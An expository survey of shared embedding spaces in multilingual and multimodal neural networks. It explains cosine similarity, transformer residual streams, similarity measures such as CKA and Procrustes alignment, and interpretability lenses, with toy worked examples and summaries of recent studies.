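# Shared embedding spaces across modalities and languages in neural networks

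## Embeddings, transformer layers and the ways a code can be shared

A shared embedding space is a space of vectors (lists of numbers) in which neural networks represent more than one kind of input, such as English and Chinese sentences, photographs and their captions, or recordings and their transcripts. In 2013 researchers found that a simple linear transformation could map the vectors of English words onto those of Spanish words. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) describes this as the first of many similar results. Many researchers now suspect that networks that handle dozens of languages, or both text and pictures, use one common code for meaning, whatever language or medium it is expressed in. How far that is true depends on what "common" means, and writers have used the word in at least five senses.

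### Vectors and directions

An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that a network uses to represent an input or part of one. A text model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each token in a table learned in training. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (Bogdanov and Huang, 2026) examines small open models whose vectors each have between 2,048 and 3,072 entries. The positions of the vectors relative to one another matter more than any single entry, which seldom has a meaning that anyone can name.

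It helps to picture a vector as an arrow from a fixed origin. The usual measure of likeness between two arrows is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Here x · y is the dot product (the sum of the products of the two lists' matching entries) and ‖x‖ is the length of x. The arrows (3, 4) and (6, 8) have cosine 1 because they point the same way, although one is twice as long. The arrows (3, 4) and (4, −3) are at right angles and have cosine 0. Arrows pointing in opposite directions have cosine −1.

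Direction carries meaning because almost every operation inside a network begins with a dot product between the incoming vector and a list of learned weights. For vectors of a given length, the dot product depends only on the angle between them. If the vectors for plural nouns all lean slightly towards one direction, any later part of the network can detect plurality by taking a dot product with that direction. Models that compare images with text typically discard length altogether by scaling every vector to length one and then comparing by cosine, as *Spherical Interpolation for Backward-Compatible Multimodal Representations* (2026) describes.

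A raw cosine is still hard to interpret. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) reports that in one image-text model, cosines between two photographs or between two captions cluster at positive values, while cosines between a photograph and a caption are nearer zero. A value of 0.3 might thus be low for two photographs but high for a photograph and a caption. To deal with this, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, compare an English sentence with its Chinese translation and with an unrelated Chinese sentence. They count the first cosine as evidence only to the extent that it exceeds the second.

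### How a transformer carries a vector to a word

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that consist of a stack of layers with the same plan. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, write out the calculation in one line. If h(i, ℓ) stands for the vector at token position i after layer ℓ, then

h(i, ℓ) = h(i, ℓ − 1) + f(ℓ), where f(ℓ) depends on the vectors at positions 1 to i after layer ℓ − 1.

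The starting value h(i, 0) is the token's embedding. Each layer calculates its f in two stages. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward network then works on each position separately. The plus sign means that a layer adds to the vector at its position instead of replacing it, then passes the sum on. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and they call its value at one position after one layer a hidden state. Every later layer can use whatever one layer adds, and if an experimenter alters the stream at layer 10, every layer from 11 upwards works on the altered version.

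In the prompt "The capital of France is", the stream at the position of "France" begins as a vector for that token and gathers more information as it passes through the layers. Attention can copy some of that information to the position of "is", where the model has to produce the next word. The unembedding is a matrix with one column for each token in the vocabulary, and a token's score is the dot product of its column with the last hidden state at "is". A further step turns the scores into probabilities. "Paris" gets the highest score if the last hidden state points far enough in the direction of its column.

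The last state is a sum, so the score it gives a word is also a sum. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) uses this to split a word's score into the contributions of the separate blocks. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) points out that the unembedding can also be applied to hidden states from the middle of the model, because the stream has the same number of entries at every depth. Researchers rely heavily on this to find out what intermediate states contain.

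### Three designs

A modality is a kind of input, such as text, images or sound. Languages are kinds of text, not modalities. Engineers commonly use three methods to combine different inputs in one system, and these differ in how much sharing the training requires.

The first way is to train two encoders to agree. The standard example is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. One network turns an image into a vector, and another turns a caption into a vector of the same length. Training raises the cosine between an image and its own caption and lowers the cosine between the image and other captions. According to *Sparse CLIP* (2026), the pairs come from the web and the trained model is useful well beyond them. To classify a photograph, for example, a user can embed phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and choose the one with the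 highest cosine. *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026) lists other models with the same aim, including SigLIP, a later image-text model, and CLAP, which pairs sound with text. These models are trained to make the modalities agree only at the output, and the inner layers of the two encoders are not connected.

A second design feeds the output of a vision encoder into a language model. In LLaVA, an open vision-language model, the vision encoder produces a vector for each patch of an image, a small connecting network converts each vector to the width of the language model's residual stream, and the language model then processes the patches like tokens. *MMNeuron* (2024) follows these converted features through the layers of the language model. Training rewards correct text about the image, but does not directly reward giving a patch of sky a vector similar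 to that of the word "sky", and the unembedding normally has columns for words but not for patches. SALMONN applies the same design to audio.

In the third design, a single language model learns to predict the next token in text from many languages, using one embedding table, one stack of layers and one unembedding. It needs no translations. The mixture of languages varies widely between models. Of those that Wu and colleagues tested, Llama 2 and Llama 3 learned mostly from English, Baichuan-2 mostly from Chinese, and BLOOM from a fairly balanced mixture. Running all languages through the same weights does not guarantee a shared code, because, as Wu and colleagues point out, the model could divide the residual stream into separate regions, one for each kind of input, and handle each separately.

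### Five things that "shared" can mean

The weakest claim is that two sets of vectors have the same number of dimensions. The third design guarantees this for all languages, and the second guarantees it for images and text. In *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show that vectors can meet this condition with little other similarity. They built pairs of artificial languages from tree-shaped grammars. The two languages in a pair have the same rules at the upper levels of the tree, which stand for meaning, but different rules and symbols at the lower levels, which stand for vocabulary and surface grammar. Two sentences are translations of each other if they have the same upper tree. The researchers then trained transformers with a 512-entry residual stream on both languages. With few training sentences, the vectors for translated sentences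 showed little similarity of any kind, although both languages used the same 512 entries. Similarity appeared in the middle layers as the training set grew.

Matching geometry is a more substantial claim. Two sets of vectors have matching geometry when they have the same internal arrangement, though they may lie in different places or coordinates. For example, one could tabulate the similarity between every pair in a set of a thousand English sentences, then do the same for their French translations. If the two tables agree, the geometries match. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, write that for any two inputs, the similarity one representation assigns to the pair must correspond to the similarity the other assigns. Two maps of a town can satisfy this even if one is upside down. Because only the similarities are compared, the two sets of vectors need not have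 the same number of dimensions, so matching geometry does not imply the weakest claim.

Co-location requires more than matching geometry. Inputs with the same meaning must lie near each other in one space, with no mapping fitted between them. The clearest case of matching geometry without co-location comes from Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*. They took language models from the Goldfish family, which share an architecture but were each trained on a single language, with separate vocabularies and texts. They computed one vector per sentence at the final layer and checked whether the nearest vector in another language's model belonged to the right translation. It did 0.2% of the time. They then used some of the sentence pairs to fit a rotation, which turns the whole cloud of vectors without changing any distance or angle within it. On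 the remaining sentences, the nearest vector was now the right translation 88.7% of the time, while their score for geometric similarity was 0.713 both before and after the rotation. Since a rotation cannot change the arrangement of the vectors, the two models must already have had much the same geometry, in unrelated coordinates.

Their method used a rotation, which requires vectors with the same number of dimensions on both sides, as *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) stresses. Zhou and colleagues supplied the translations used to fit it. Such pairs may not always be necessary, since *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) reports that matching geometry alone is enough to recover a coarse correspondence between images and text.

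Separately trained models can be expected to use different coordinates, but more surprisingly, a single model can also use different coordinates for two languages. When Doshi and colleagues trained a network on their two languages and kept every sentence in a single language, the geometries of the two languages came to match, but a simple classifier fitted on language A failed on language B, however much data they added. Including sentences that mixed the two languages fixed this, and the rarer the mixing, the more data the network needed.

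Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, offer an explanation of why a shared network may leave two languages unaligned. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition that wraps round at 113 (so that 112 + 3 = 2), in two "languages" with entirely separate symbols for the numbers. After training, the answers in both languages varied along nearly the same few directions of the residual stream, but the same number pointed in unrelated directions in the two languages, with an average cosine of 0.015. They attribute this to the fact that addition does not determine which symbols correspond. Doubling every number in a correct sum, for example, keeps it correct, so 3 + 4 = 7 becomes 6 + 8 = 14. They counted 12,656 relabellings that leave every addition true. When they also trained the model to pick the larger of two numbers, the only relabelling that still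 worked was the one that leaves each number unchanged, and the average cosine rose to 0.843. The experiment shows that two languages can share weights and a region of the residual stream without sharing a code, though a one-layer model of arithmetic is very different from a model of natural text, which contains names, digits and passages of translation that tie languages together.

Co-location does seem to occur in real multilingual models, at least in the relative sense. Wu and colleagues ran 5,260 English–Chinese sentence pairs through four models and found, without fitting any mapping, that translations lay closer together than unrelated sentences, most clearly in the middle layers.

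A fourth claim is that the same neurons or sparse features respond to both kinds of input. Neurons are the individual units of the network. A sparse feature is a direction in activation space that is active on few inputs and often has a nameable meaning. Researchers find such features with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that learns to rebuild each hidden state from a few active entries. Bogdanov and Huang's autoencoders use 128 active features at a time out of 8,192 to 12,288. CLIP co-locates images and captions, again in the relative sense that a caption lies nearer to its own image than other captions do, but it shares few features between them. *Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces* (2025) found that most sparse features of CLIP and SigLIP respond mainly to images or mainly to text. The modalities are connected through pairs of features,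 one from each modality, that have similar directions and respond to related inputs.

That finding may partly reflect the autoencoder used. *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces* proves that, under certain technical assumptions, whenever an aligned space has a set of features split by modality, it also has an unsplit set whose features line up better across modalities. An autoencoder finds one of several possible ways to decompose the same vectors, so any claim that two languages "use the same features" depends partly on the autoencoder. Neurons involve no such choice, though their meanings are often harder to name.

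### Interchangeability, and what follows from what

Interchangeability, the most demanding of the five, means that a representation from one language or modality can replace its counterpart from another and the model still works correctly. Researchers test it with activation patching, in which they copy a hidden state from one run of the model into another and observe the output. Dumas and colleagues gave Llama 2 a prompt asking for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". They replaced the hidden state at that word's position with an average of the hidden states for "book", collected from prompts in several languages. The model produced the Chinese word for "book", and averaging over languages improved its translation. If each language had its own incompatible code for books, the average should have been incoherent. The replacement worked when it began at layers 0 to 15, but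 when it began later, the model still translated "lemon".

Finding that a feature is active in every language is not enough to conclude that it does the same work in each. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, looked in Google's Gemma 2 model for sparse features that become active when a prompt asks for a translation. They found 22 that recurred in all four of their settings, which varied the source language, the target language and the language of the instruction. They then doubled each feature or set it to zero while the model translated. Only one feature improved the translations in all four settings when doubled and made them worse when removed. The effects of the other 21 were small or changed sign from setting to setting. The same procedure on Gemma 3 also gave 22 recurring features, one of which had a consistent effect. The experiment tested whether features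 influence translation, not, strictly, whether they can be exchanged between languages. Most of the features with little effect had little effect even in the setting where Nguyen and colleagues had found them, so the results do not show features doing different jobs in different languages.

Bogdanov and Huang had five models solve the same school mathematics problems in six languages and, for pairs of languages, exchanged the values of the features active in both. They also trained a second set of autoencoders with an added incentive to give the same problem similar features in every language. This raised geometric similarity at nearly every layer they examined. In Gemma 3, though, exchanging features from the new autoencoders disturbed the model's output more than exchanging features from the ordinary ones, at all 16 layers they tested. They write that geometry, active features and exchange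 are three levels that "need not agree".

Hidden states that are close together can still lead to different predictions, because a small difference in the right direction is enough to change the predicted word. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) reports that an ambiguous word's hidden states in two contexts looked alike in the final layer, but swapping them changed the model's prediction.

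If every sentence and its translation had the same vector, the two languages would also have the same geometry and activate the same features, and swapping one vector for the other would change nothing. If translations are only within a small distance d of each other, the distance between two English sentences and the distance between their translations differ by at most 2d, so the geometries still match to within that error. But the translations may not activate the same features, because a feature may switch on or off at a threshold, and they may not be interchangeable, because later layers may amplify the remaining difference. Few of the reverse implications hold. For example, two hidden states may be far apart and still interchangeable if they differ only in ways that no later layer uses.

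Experimenters can also test a looser form of interchangeability by fitting a mapping first. Zhou and colleagues took the hidden state for a country from their English model, applied the rotation they had already fitted, and substituted it for the hidden state of a different country in the German model. In 85% of cases, the German model then gave a higher probability to the substituted country's capital, compared with 98% when the replacement came from the German model itself and about 50% for random vectors. Without the rotation, the substitution did worse than chance. The scoring is generous because a rise in probability counts as a success even when the answer stays the same. Even so, this is good evidence that the two models have matching geometry that the German model can use after a fitted rotation. It is not evidence that they share a code.

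Even a successful exchange is limited evidence of a shared code. In model stitching, researchers join the early layers of one network to the late layers of another. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) discusses networks that had learned to use different visual cues for the same task but still worked when stitched together, and agrees with earlier research that the resulting similarity is misleading. Landau and Keren raise a related difficulty about geometry, arguing that two systems may organise their inputs alike without this settling what any of the vectors represents. A common code, in any of the five senses of the term, thus does not amount to a language of thought, an inner medium of symbols that combine by syntactic rules.

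Which of these five claims the evidence supports probably depends on the network, the inputs and the layer. In the final layers of the models that Zhou and colleagues compared, geometric similarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.82 for English and German and 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic. Using their ordinary autoencoders, Bogdanov and Huang found that languages shared 87–96% of active features in Gemma 3 at every layer they examined, but only 4–6% in Llama 3.2. In the two Qwen3 models, the share rose from 11–15% in the earliest of those layers to 50–62% in later ones.

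## Comparing two embedding spaces: CKA, neighbour overlap, retrieval and rotation

Zhou and colleagues used centred kernel alignment (CKA) to measure geometric similarity between separately trained models. Researchers also compare embedding spaces by measuring mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, testing cross-lingual retrieval, or fitting an orthogonal Procrustes rotation. These methods can give very different results for the same vectors.

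Suppose an English model represents "dog" as (1, 0), "cat" as (0.8, 0.6) and "car" as (0, 1), while a French model represents "chien" as (0, 1), "chat" as (−0.6, 0.8) and "voiture" as (−1, 0). The French vectors are the English ones rotated by 90 degrees. All six vectors have length one, so the dot product of any two equals their cosine similarity.

### Comparing tables of similarities

To calculate CKA, one gives both models the same n inputs, or inputs and their translations, and subtracts from each vector the average of its own set. Then one fills in a table K, in which K(i, j) is the dot product of vectors i and j in the first model, and a table L for the second model. CKA is the cosine between the two tables, treated as two long lists of numbers:

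CKA = Σ K(i, j) L(i, j) / √( Σ K(i, j)² × Σ L(i, j)² )

The sums run over all pairs of inputs, and the score lies between 0 and 1. In the example, the dot products before centring are 0.8 for dog and cat, 0.6 for cat and car, and 0 for dog and car. The French words have the same three dot products, and centring changes both tables in the same way, so CKA is 1.

Rotating, shifting or uniformly scaling one of the spaces does not change CKA. CKA can therefore show that two spaces have matching geometry, but not that corresponding items lie in the same place.

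CKA does change if one stretches a space more in some directions than in others. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), who brought CKA into the study of neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, wanted this property. They proved that a measure that ignores every invertible linear map, including stretches, cannot distinguish any two representations that have at least as many dimensions as there are inputs, provided the inputs' vectors are linearly independent. This matters for language models because they often have thousands of dimensions, while experimenters may use only a few hundred sentences. Kornblith and colleagues also found that CKA could match corresponding layers of networks trained from different random starts, where earlier measures failed.

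Mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap uses only the information about which inputs are close to which. For each input i, one lists the k inputs with the most similar vectors in the first space, N(i), and in the second, M(i), and counts how many appear in both lists:

overlap = (1/n) Σ |N(i) ∩ M(i)| / k

With k = 1, "dog" and "cat" are each other's nearest neighbours, and the nearest neighbour of "car" is "cat". The French words have the corresponding neighbours, so the overlap is 1.

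Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, chose neighbour overlap after finding only a very weak trend towards alignment with CKA, even between models of one modality. They argue that CKA is too strict for their purpose because it counts the precise similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates. Neighbour overlap is also evidence of matching geometry, but only locally. Two spaces could place the same animals near each other and still differ in how far animals are from vehicles.

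Rotating a space does not change neighbour overlap, but adding the same vector to every point can. Huh and colleagues scale each vector to length one before finding its neighbours, which is equivalent to ranking them by cosine similarity. Adding (5, 5) to every French vector in the example leaves CKA at 1, but the French vectors then point in nearly the same direction from the origin, and the small angles between them give a different neighbour ranking. The nearest neighbour of both "chien" and "chat" becomes "voiture", and the nearest neighbour of "voiture" becomes "chien". None of these matches the English, so the overlap falls from 1 to 0.

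### Finding the translation

Cross-lingual retrieval is a direct test of co-location. For each sentence in one language, one picks the sentence in the other language whose vector has the highest cosine with it. Accuracy is the proportion of picks that are the right translation. These are the cosines for the toy example:

| | chien | chat | voiture |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0 | −0.6 | −1 |
| cat | 0.6 | 0 | −0.8 |
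| car | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |

"Chien" has the highest cosine in every row, so retrieval is right for "dog" and wrong for "cat" and "car". Accuracy is one in three, no better than guessing. Vector lengths don't affect retrieval by cosine, but rotating or shifting one of the spaces can change the results. High accuracy shows that translations lie closer to each other than to other sentences.

A word like "chien", which is the nearest neighbour of many others, is known as a hub, and hubs are a common problem in real spaces too. Researchers often correct for them by a method called CSLS (cross-domain similarity local scaling), which lowers the score of any vector that is close to everything:

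score(i, j) = 2 cos(x(i), y(j)) − r(i) − q(j)

Here r(i) is the average cosine between source sentence i and its k nearest target sentences, and q(j) is the same for target sentence j and its k nearest source sentences. The correction does not help in the toy example. Whether k is 1, 2 or 3, only "dog" is matched to its translation, because the two sets of vectors are in different coordinates.

### Rotating one space onto the other

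The orthogonal Procrustes method starts from known pairs, such as words and their translations, and finds the rotation R that brings them closest together:

minimise Σ ‖x(i) R − y(i)‖², subject to RᵀR = I

The condition RᵀR = I restricts R to rotations, possibly combined with a reflection. Let X and Y be matrices with one row for each vector, and let M = XᵀY. Singular value decomposition splits M into a rotation, a stretch and another rotation, M = UΣVᵀ. Leaving out the stretch gives the exact solution, R = UVᵀ.

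In the example, M has the rows (−0.48, 1.64) and (−1.36, 0.48), and R has the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). R rotates any point (a, b) by 90 degrees to (−b, a). This maps each of the three English vectors exactly onto its translation, and retrieval is correct for all three.

Testing the rotation on pairs not used to fit it would be fairer. Fitting to "dog" and "cat" alone gives the same R, which sends "car" to "voiture". One pair is not enough to determine R, because a reflection that swaps the two coordinates also sends "dog" to "chien" but sends "car" to (1, 0), the opposite of "voiture". Real spaces have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so researchers need correspondingly more pairs.

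Procrustes removes differences in rotation, and researchers often centre both sets of vectors first to remove differences in position. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) uses this procedure inside a single language model to rotate the hidden states of other languages onto those of English. Good retrieval after fitting is evidence that the two spaces have matching geometry, but not that corresponding items were in the same place before fitting. None of the four methods tests for shared features or interchangeability.

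A more flexible map doesn't always work better. Zhou and colleagues also tried affine maps (a general linear map plus a shift) and small neural networks. These maps brought the paired vectors closer together on average but made retrieval worse, because they did not preserve the angles that retrieval depends on. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* reports a similar result in image recognition, where a rotation aligned the later layers of networks trained from different random starts as accurately as a general linear map did.

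### From bilingual dictionaries to language models

Researchers first used these methods on tables of word vectors. In 2013 they used a small dictionary to fit a linear map between two such tables, and the main improvement after that was to restrict the map to rotations. *Unsupervised Hyperalignment for Multilingual Word Embeddings* (2018) credits this step to Xing and colleagues in 2015, and the exact solution to Schönemann, who published it in 1966. *Offline bilingual word vectors, orthogonal transformations and the inverted softmax* (2017) extended retrieval from words to sentences. It reports how often the true translation of an English sentence ranked in the top five or ten among 200,000 Italian sentences. *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (2017) fitted the map without a dictionary.

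Later work questioned the assumption that word vectors in different languages differ only by a rotation. *Loss in Translation* (2018) reports that removing the restriction to rotations does not hurt performance when training optimises retrieval directly. Zhou and colleagues found a different result for sentences, but they fitted their maps to minimise distance. In 2020, Conneau and colleagues applied the method to transformers. They trained a separate BERT model (an early transformer for text) on each language and aligned the models with a linear map.

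Current studies generally retrieve sentences by their hidden states. *Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni* (2026), a study of small models trained on text that mixes languages, averages each sentence's hidden states over its tokens, applies CSLS and averages the retrieval scores from the two directions. *From Neurons to Semantics* (2025) instead builds sentence vectors from neuron activations in Llama 3.1-8B and scores retrieval in both directions on FLORES-200 and Tatoeba, two collections of translated sentences.

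Retrieval accuracy can depend heavily on the direction of the search. *Gluing Local Contexts into Global Meaning* (2026) tested 100 English–French sentence pairs at layer 21 of Llama-3-8B, without rotation. Retrieval was correct 82% of the time in one direction and 59% in the other, compared with 1% by chance. Both figures are far above the 0.2% that Zhou and colleagues obtained between separately trained models before rotation, which suggests that English and French occupy at least roughly the same region of the space at that layer of Llama.

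### Chance, layers and token positions

Unrelated representations can share some neighbours by chance. If two models each pick k neighbours independently at random from a collection of n inputs, the expected overlap is about k/n, or 0.0098 for k = 10 and n = 1,024, as Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Back into Plato's Cave*. The exact value is k/(n − 1), since an input cannot be its own neighbour. Overlap also rises to 1 as k approaches n, whatever the models, so scores for different k or n are not directly comparable. Koepke and colleagues found that, at a fixed k, the overlap between image and text models fell sharply as they enlarged the collection.

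Chance is a more serious problem for CKA. In the toy example, even if one wrongly pairs "dog" with "voiture" and "car" with "chien", CKA is still 0.95. The score is also inflated when the vectors have many dimensions and there are few inputs. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give a formula for the score that unrelated random data can be expected to reach. For two spaces with d dimensions each, it simplifies to

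d / (d + n + 1)

For 200 inputs and 8,192 dimensions, this gives 0.976. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same figure from running the experiment on random vectors.

The cause is the diagonals of the two tables. Random high-dimensional vectors are nearly at right angles, so each table has large values on the diagonal, where each input is compared with itself, and values near zero elsewhere. The two diagonals match whatever the inputs are. A debiased version of CKA sets the diagonals to zero and makes further corrections, which reduced Tang and colleagues' score from 0.976 to 0.001. Murphy and colleagues show that the fault also affects real data. When they compared image networks with magnetic recordings of brain activity (MEG), uncorrected CKA was the same whether they matched the recordings with the right images or shuffled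 them.

Shuffling is thus a useful control. For each pair of languages, Zhou and colleagues calculated CKA once with the true translations and once with one language's sentences in random order. On FLORES, averaged over 36 language pairs at the last layer, CKA was 0.78 (0.17 shuffled) when they combined each sentence's tokens into one vector with more weight on later tokens, and 0.72 (0.15 shuffled) when they used a plain average. It was 0.38 (0.03 shuffled) when they compared individual words with their translations. The true translations scored far higher than the shuffled ones each time, but the size of the score depended heavily on which method they used.

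The choice of layer also affects the score. Huh and colleagues averaged over the caption's tokens, since the last token alone gave no strong sign of alignment. They then compared every layer of a language model with every layer of a vision model and reported the best score. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out that the best of many scores tends to be high even when the representations are unrelated. A deeper model can therefore seem more aligned just because it has more layers to choose from. The paper proposes calibrating every score, including the best score across layers, against scores from shuffled pairs.

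### Do untrained models agree more than trained ones?

Shuffling shows how much of a score depends on correct pairing, but not how much of it comes from training. To measure the effect of training, researchers compare trained models with randomly initialised ones of the same architecture. Usama and Chang (2026) report in *Convergence Without Understanding* that the untrained models were, surprisingly, more alike than the trained ones.

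Usama and Chang compared 14 instruction-tuned language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on 800 problems, 200 each from tests of school mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday reasoning. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of each problem and calculated uncorrected CKA for all 91 pairs of models. Average CKA was 0.864 for randomly initialised models and 0.612 for trained ones. Neighbour overlap was also higher for the untrained models, at 0.592 compared with 0.435. They conclude that the transformer design makes models similar at the outset and that training makes them less similar.

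The CKA result is weak evidence for this. With 800 inputs, the formula for unrelated random data gives 0.72 for vectors with 2,048 dimensions and 0.84 for 4,096, which are common widths for models of this size. Much of the untrained score could therefore be bias. The bias probably affects trained models less, since their hidden states tend to vary mainly along a few directions and so behave as if they had fewer dimensions. The average for trained models also combines very different layers, with a CKA of 0.000 at the embedding layer and 0.944 in the middle layers. The middle-layer value is higher than the untrained average. A value of exactly zero is suspicious, and would arise if every prompt ended in the same token, because the embeddings at that position would be identical.

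Tang and colleagues ran a similar comparison with debiased CKA and found the opposite. They tested seven models on 200 questions. Like Usama and Chang, they used TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and took the hidden state of the last token. The trained models averaged 0.69 and the re-initialised ones 0.46. Four of the models have the same names and sizes in both studies, so debiasing is a likely reason for the difference, though the choice of problems and layers may also play a part. Even with debiasing, the untrained models score well above zero, which supports Usama and Chang's more modest claim that some similarity is present before training.

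Bias in CKA cannot explain their result for neighbour overlap, where the overlap expected by chance is only about 0.01. Untrained networks may group prompts by surface features, such as shared words or format, and so all produce much the same neighbours. The four tests that Usama and Chang combined differ in format, which would strengthen the effect. Training might then replace these groupings with others that vary more between models. Testing this would require prompts with the same format and length.

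Other comparisons with untrained models also disagree. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in the middle layers of Qwen2 and FLAN-T5, the untrained versions seemed more aligned than the trained ones by both CKA and Procrustes. It attributes this to a few dimensions with very large values, which dominate both measures more strongly in trained models. The full comparison covered only this pair. *The Platonic Defense* (2026), which studies self-supervised encoders, reports alignment 30 to 100 times higher in trained models than in randomly initialised ones.

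## Reading and editing intermediate layers: lenses, sparse features and patching

CKA, neighbour overlap and retrieval compare whole sets of vectors but don't show what a particular vector contains. Researchers decode individual hidden states into words, languages or sparse features to find out what a model has computed partway through its layers. They then alter the states to check whether the model uses the information they found.

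### The logit lens

The simplest of these methods, the logit lens, dates from 2020. It applies the unembedding to an intermediate hidden state h as if it were the last one, which amounts to setting everything that later layers add to zero:

logit lens(h) = softmax(U norm(h))

Here U is the unembedding, norm is the rescaling the model applies before U, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to each score and dividing each result by their sum.

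Suppose a model has a vocabulary of two words, with unembedding vectors (1, 0) for "dog" and (0, 1) for "chien". Without normalization, the hidden state (2, 1) gives "dog" a score of 2 and "chien" a score of 1. The probability of "dog" is then e² / (e² + e¹), or 73%.

The logit lens assumes that a concept already lies along the direction it will have at the output, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes. This is more plausible for late layers, because the remaining layers add little. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2 but poorly on several later models. In more than half of the layers of the multilingual model BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the top word was often the input token.

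"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" also reports that the logit lens is biased towards some vocabulary items. In GPT-Neo, the lens's probabilities, averaged over many texts, differed from the model's real output by about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits. A bias towards English tokens could make a layer seem to be working in English whatever the input was.

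### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues traced part of the problem to drift. The directions along which hidden states vary most change gradually from layer to layer, so the final unembedding may misread an earlier state. Their tuned lens corrects for this with a learned matrix A and a learned constant vector b for each layer:

tuned lens(h) = softmax(U norm(A h + b))

The tuned lens uses a matrix A and a vector b, trained to make its output match the model's final output as closely as possible while the model stays unchanged. It had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted the next token better.

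In the toy example, suppose the learned A swaps the two coordinates and b is zero. Training would produce such a map if the later layers usually made this swap. The state (2, 1) becomes (1, 2), and the tuned lens gives "chien" a probability of 73%. The same state therefore decodes to English with the logit lens and to French with the tuned lens. Each reading is correct for what it measures, since the logit lens shows which word's output direction the state is closest to now, while the tuned lens predicts which word the model will eventually produce.

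The tuned lens is risky for studying intermediate steps because it is trained to predict the model's final output. If a model passed through an English word on the way to a French one, the lens could skip the English word.

### The Jacobian lens

Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced a third lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). A Jacobian is a matrix of rates of change. In this case it shows how much each entry of the last hidden state would change after a tiny change to each entry of the state at layer ℓ. The researchers calculate this for the last hidden state at the same position t and at every later position t′, then average over positions and 1,000 prompts:

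J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(t′, L) / ∂h(t, ℓ), over all t, all t′ ≥ t and all prompts

Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(U norm(J(ℓ) h))

L is the last layer. If J(ℓ) is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the formula reduces to the logit lens. Averaging is meant to find words that a state generally makes the model more likely to produce, now or later, rather than words it happens to promote in one prompt.

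One test prompt required Claude Sonnet 4.5 to identify Mars before it could answer "red". The Jacobian lens showed "color", "Mars" and "red" in that order as the layers went deeper. The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but meaningless fragments below them. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the model onwards. Across six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts, the Jacobian lens recovered the concepts most reliably, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two sets. Through most of the network it was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, but its developers do not consider this a defect because they did not design it for that.

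The tuned lens also had a subtler fault in roughly the first third of the model. Its matrix had almost no effect there, and nearly all the difference between the tuned lens and the logit lens came from the constant b, which is the same for every input.

The Jacobian lens has one direction for each vocabulary token, so a concept that takes several tokens to write appears only in pieces, if at all. For example, in a transcript about blackmail, the top entries included "black". The output is a ranked list of separate words, so finding "spider", "legs" and "eight" together does not show how the model relates them. In about the first third of the layers, most readings are noise, and the Anthropic researchers could not tell whether those layers contain nothing that the model could put into words or whether the lens fails to read them.

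*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) supports the second explanation. The lens approximates a curved function with a straight line, and it uses an average of local slopes instead of the best straight line. The errors from both approximations grow with the number of layers in between.

The average may not even resemble the cases it summarises. If the later layers of the toy model leave the two coordinates alone in half of all prompts and swap them in the other half, then every entry of J is 0.5. The state (2, 1) becomes (1.5, 1.5), and the lens gives "dog" and "chien" 50% each, although no prompt treats the state that way. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, found a mismatch of this kind in four open models, where the average Jacobian differed clearly from the individual ones. They show that the strength of the lens's response to a direction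 v is a product of three quantities:

‖J v‖ = a(v) × ρ₁(v) × ρ₂(v)

The first is the average size of v's effect on the output. The other two lie between 0 and 1 and measure how steady the effect is across token positions and how consistent it is across contexts. The topic of a document would score well on steadiness, but the type of the current word would not, because it changes too quickly. The lens can therefore miss a direction with a large effect that varies from place to place. It can also pick out directions that account for very little of the variation in the hidden states, because the formula does not include that variation.

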